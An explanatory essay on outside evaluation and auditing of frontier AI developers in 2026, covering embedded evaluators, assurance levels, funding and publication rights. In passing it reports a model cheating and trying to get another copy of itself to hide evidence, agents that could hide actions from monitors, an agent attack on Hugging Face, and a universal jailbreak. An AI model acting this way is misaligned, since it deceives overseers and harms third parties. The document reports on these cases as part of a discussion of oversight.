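A company has ordinary commercial reasons not to describe a product before launch, but these end at launch and don't apply to a vetted evaluator, who is most useful before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. For instance, a model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. And if a company shelves a model, as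 OpenAI did with GPT‑6.1 Astra, a rule of silence until launch would keep the public from ever learning anything about it.

A company that wants to release a model quickly has a reason to cut its review short. An evaluator who first sees the model a week before launch must either delay the launch or do a shallow review, and the obvious remedy is to give the evaluator access earlier. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with automated monitoring of things that change daily. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically once a key assumption behind them is no longer true.

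None of the five reasons justifies refusing a vetted evaluator altogether. Companies also want to avoid the embarrassment of bad findings, though they are less likely to mention this motive. Outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or the company's reputation.

### GPT‑5.5 and the fix that nobody outside confirmed

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑5.5 to the general public although it was among the most capable models at cyberattacks. The company relied on safeguards that made the model refuse dangerous requests from users it had not vetted. The UK AI Security Institute tested these safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a way past them that works across many different requests. Finding it took six hours of expert red teaming, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

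OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own campaigns with outside red teamers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But the institute could not run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration".

Both statements can be true. Blocking every verified jailbreak is similar to passing the shop's set of past failures, because both show that the known faults are gone. It doesn't show how long a skilled team would need to find a new jailbreak, which is what the institute's six hours measured.

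A rough calculation shows what a retest could have added. Suppose testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate, once every *M* hours on average. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then

P(no jailbreak) = e^(−*T*/*M*)

If the fix had achieved nothing and *M* was still six hours, a team would find nothing in a six-hour retest about 37% of the time, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the fix helped. In an 18-hour retest, the team would find nothing only about 5% of the time, so a clean result would have been fairly good evidence.

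The real uncertainty is larger because the six hours are a single observation, so the true average for the original safeguards could plausibly be anything from under two hours to over 200. The rate is also unlikely to be constant, since testers learn as they go. Even so, two or three days of expert time is little compared with the effort of launching a flagship model.

Secrecy probably doesn't explain the gap, because the institute already knew the jailbreak, had tested the model and had the expertise. The remaining explanations are speed or a practical obstacle that Transformer does not identify.

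Transformer accepts that the updated safeguards may be robust, and notes that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. It objects that the public has only OpenAI's word for this, and that a company has no obligation to listen to the institute. This is an old problem. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a warning about GPT‑4 from ARC, the research centre where METR began, that nobody could reliably judge the launch model's risky capabilities without experiments on the final version. The post also describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as a pilot of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures".

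The shop could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the payment company's tester talks the agent into an unauthorised refund within two hours, and the engineers rewrite the instructions overnight. Under the shop's own rules, the agent with the new instructions is a new candidate. Her finding now applies to an agent that no customer will use, so she should get a chance to test the new one before the trial begins.

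### Five questions about an outside review

Anyone who reads that an independent organisation has tested a system can ask:

1. Was the version the evaluator tested the one that the developer released?
2. What could the evaluator see and do, and for how long?
3. Who chose the evaluator, and who paid?
4. Who could block or change what the evaluator published?
5. Could the finding have changed the decision?

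For GPT‑5.5's safeguards, the answer to the first question was no, so the other questions hardly matter. METR's June 2026 review of GPT‑5.6 Sol produced three very different estimates of the model's abilities. It is a better example because METR answered most of the questions itself.

METR tested the final version of the model along with a "railfree" one. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. It also told METR about incidents inside the company. But METR worked through OpenAI's API and could not explore the company's internal systems.

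GPT‑5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, including by trying to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the behaviour and so would probably notice something worse. If a later model appears to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the model may have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound, since a clean result is good news only if the test would have caught misbehaviour. METR says nobody can establish that without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

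METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for such work, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. OpenAI could have declined to take part.

Publication was the weakest point, because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so readers depend on an understanding that OpenAI could have dropped. METR agrees and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

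METR had no vote on the release. It judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself, which suited the company. If METR had judged otherwise, OpenAI could have disagreed and released the model anyway.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an outside review deserves. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of whether a leading developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information.

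| Level | What the auditor does | How far off it is |
|---|---|---|
| AAL‑1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mostly judges a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL‑2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
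| AAL‑3 | Takes still less for granted about the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |
| AAL‑4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |

METR's review of GPT‑5.6 Sol would probably count as AAL‑1, since it covered one model and relied on what OpenAI chose to share. A payment company that only reads the shop's transcripts is at a similar level. The company would reach a higher level if it tested the live agent, interviewed the staff and looked at the requests left out of the report. The highest level would require ways to detect a developer that deliberately misleads its auditor, and hardware attestation might provide part of this.

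The scale helps clear up confusion, because newspapers call both a two-day visit and a four-month investigation "independent". But a level describes how thoroughly the auditor investigated, not what the auditor found. A company can get a damning report at AAL‑2, so customers learn very little from a press release that mentions only the level.

Some of the proposal's supporters also stand to gain from it. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, organisations that carry out or promote such assessments and would have more work if it succeeded. Their involvement is reasonable because they know the subject, and their call for somebody to audit the auditors would constrain them too. Still, somebody outside that group should decide how much auditing is enough.

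### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research objects that many risks depend on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model and how the company responds when a monitor raises an alarm. Testing is also harder when a model can recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to examine the internal workings of such a model, because its written reasoning may not show that it has identified a likely test.

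In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access". Within days, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, that developers not own them, govern them or be major customers, and that no payment depend on what the evaluators find. They also ask each developer to take in several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

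Four days later, OpenAI set out its own expectations in seven principles. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, they include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is standard and sensible for a security hole, as long as it has an end date. But a finding about how the company makes decisions gives attackers nothing to exploit, so delaying its publication mostly protects the company.

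METR made detailed proposals of its own on 14 October. It asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of its access. It wants to examine whether training may hide signs of worse misbehaviour, whether a developer's agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

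Anthropic announced its arrangement a day later. Reuters describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute publicly. The highest tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in it. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

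OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares two of these OpenAI agreements with two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices; six staff | Office, company laptops, and systems much like those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions |
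| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | More limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six staff for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may ask for redactions |

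Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the organisation may test at least one internal-only model but may not publish any results about such models. One of the main arguments for putting evaluators inside a company was that danger can arise before release, and this term prevents the public from seeing what they find at that stage. The unredacted findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will see them. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse.

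Apollo Research has similar rights to explain the limits of its work, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule stops Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also lets OpenAI decline to confirm an awkward but true remark. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined.

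### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She compared this to being an employee who can talk only to colleagues on an approved list.

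OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. One of its staff described the access as deep and aimed at the most sensitive tools and models. Even if all of this is true, the access still falls short of what Altman promised.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of its scope. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its facts come largely from the agreements. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and under access terms that it and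 OpenAI agree on.

The critics are right about the promise, but whether each of the four agreements is worth having is a separate question, with different answers. Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little information. Transluce and Apollo have narrower access than METR has at Anthropic, but they have negotiated the right to tell readers about its limits.

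OpenAI said its new programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. A company that has made two promises tends to measure itself against the easier one, so readers should look up both.

### What the first inside reviews found

Evaluators had worked inside OpenAI before these agreements. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher there between 21 July and 11 August to examine how the company monitors its own agents. They published a summary in October. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

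Two people found these flaws in about three weeks, in a system that OpenAI had strong reasons to get right. This is the best evidence so far that outsiders with real access notice things insiders miss. OpenAI was still expanding the system at the time, so some of the flaws might have been found anyway.

The same problem arose in the review of GPT‑5.5. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed, though they expect more openness in future.

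When time is short, an outside review can itself depend on AI work that nobody has properly checked. To investigate the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had two days at OpenAI, and later visits brought the total to six days. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

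Other reviews relied on evidence that readers had to trust without seeing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on internal test suites, monitoring data and a staff survey. METR tried to mark where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A customer can conclude that a competent outsider reviewed that part of the report, but she can't tell whether she would have agreed with METR's conclusions.

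METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, handles this better by stating near the top that, except where noted, none of the four companies had METR remove anything important to its conclusions. Every outside review could include such a statement with almost no effort, and readers could then learn something from its absence.

### Who pays, and who is available

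An evaluator has a reason to please a developer that pays it. METR avoids this by taking no money for its assessments. Transluce also takes no money for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment and workspace.

Unpaid evaluators still depend on developers for access. METR's website lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with a developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered DeepSeek or Qwen models from China, which anyone can download. An evaluator who upset Anthropic or OpenAI could lose the chance to study their unreleased models, and evaluators shouldn't have to take that risk to be candid. METR's blunt remarks on GPT‑5.6 Sol suggest that it hasn't held back.

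Each Transluce staff member who works inside OpenAI also needs the company's approval. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable. But the same power would let a company turn away a known critic, so a developer that rejects someone should have to give the evaluator a reason.

Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to change the incentives. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and people who move between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on related matters. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could take away their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises accountants in the United States, and the government would approve its standards.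 The researchers also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

The shortage of people may be a bigger obstacle than money. The same few organisations are involved in nearly every arrangement, and METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its methods miss a kind of problem, they will miss it at two of the largest developers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell replies that big banks get whole teams of them. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access gives them.

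He is probably right if the aim is to vouch for the whole company, but six people can assess a narrow claim well, as two did with OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds its proposal around specific safety claims that evaluators try to confirm or refute. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The 2026 agreements cover access at length but do much less to ensure that a bad finding stops anything.

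### An audit of whose rules?

Most of these arrangements exist because companies agreed to them. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent assessment of their safety controls. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that picks a friendly assessor or shares very little risks mainly its reputation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* presents OpenAI's new programme as a response to political pressure. California had just sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over documents that no evaluator can demand, but this happens after the harm.

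Legislators have begun to consider compulsory checks. In April 2026, AVERI endorsed an Illinois bill, HB 4705/SB 3261, which Transformer describes as building on the California and New York laws by verifying that companies follow their own safety policies. Such checks would help outsiders, who currently have no way, in most cases, to find out whether a developer skipped one of its own tests. A company that expects an auditor is also less likely to skip one.

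But such an audit can't resolve doubts about the policy itself. Suppose an auditor checks the shop's release record against version 1 of its criteria and finds full compliance. Her report doesn't mention customers whom the agent wrongly refused a refund, because version 1 sets no separate limit on such refusals.

A company that can rewrite its own policy can pass an audit by weakening that policy. An auditor should therefore list every change since the last audit and say which ones loosened a requirement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its stated policies. This helps where good outside standards exist, but for the newest risks they mostly don't. The auditor then has to rely on her own judgement, which she should explain in enough detail for others to disagree with it.

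People with different interests also suggest criteria. When a customer can't get her money back from a shop and disputes the charge, the payment company handles the complaint, so its tester asks about wrongful refusals on her first day. The head of support had already raised the point. The manager can't give either of them a figure yet, and the payment company agrees to the trial on condition that she sends one after two weeks.
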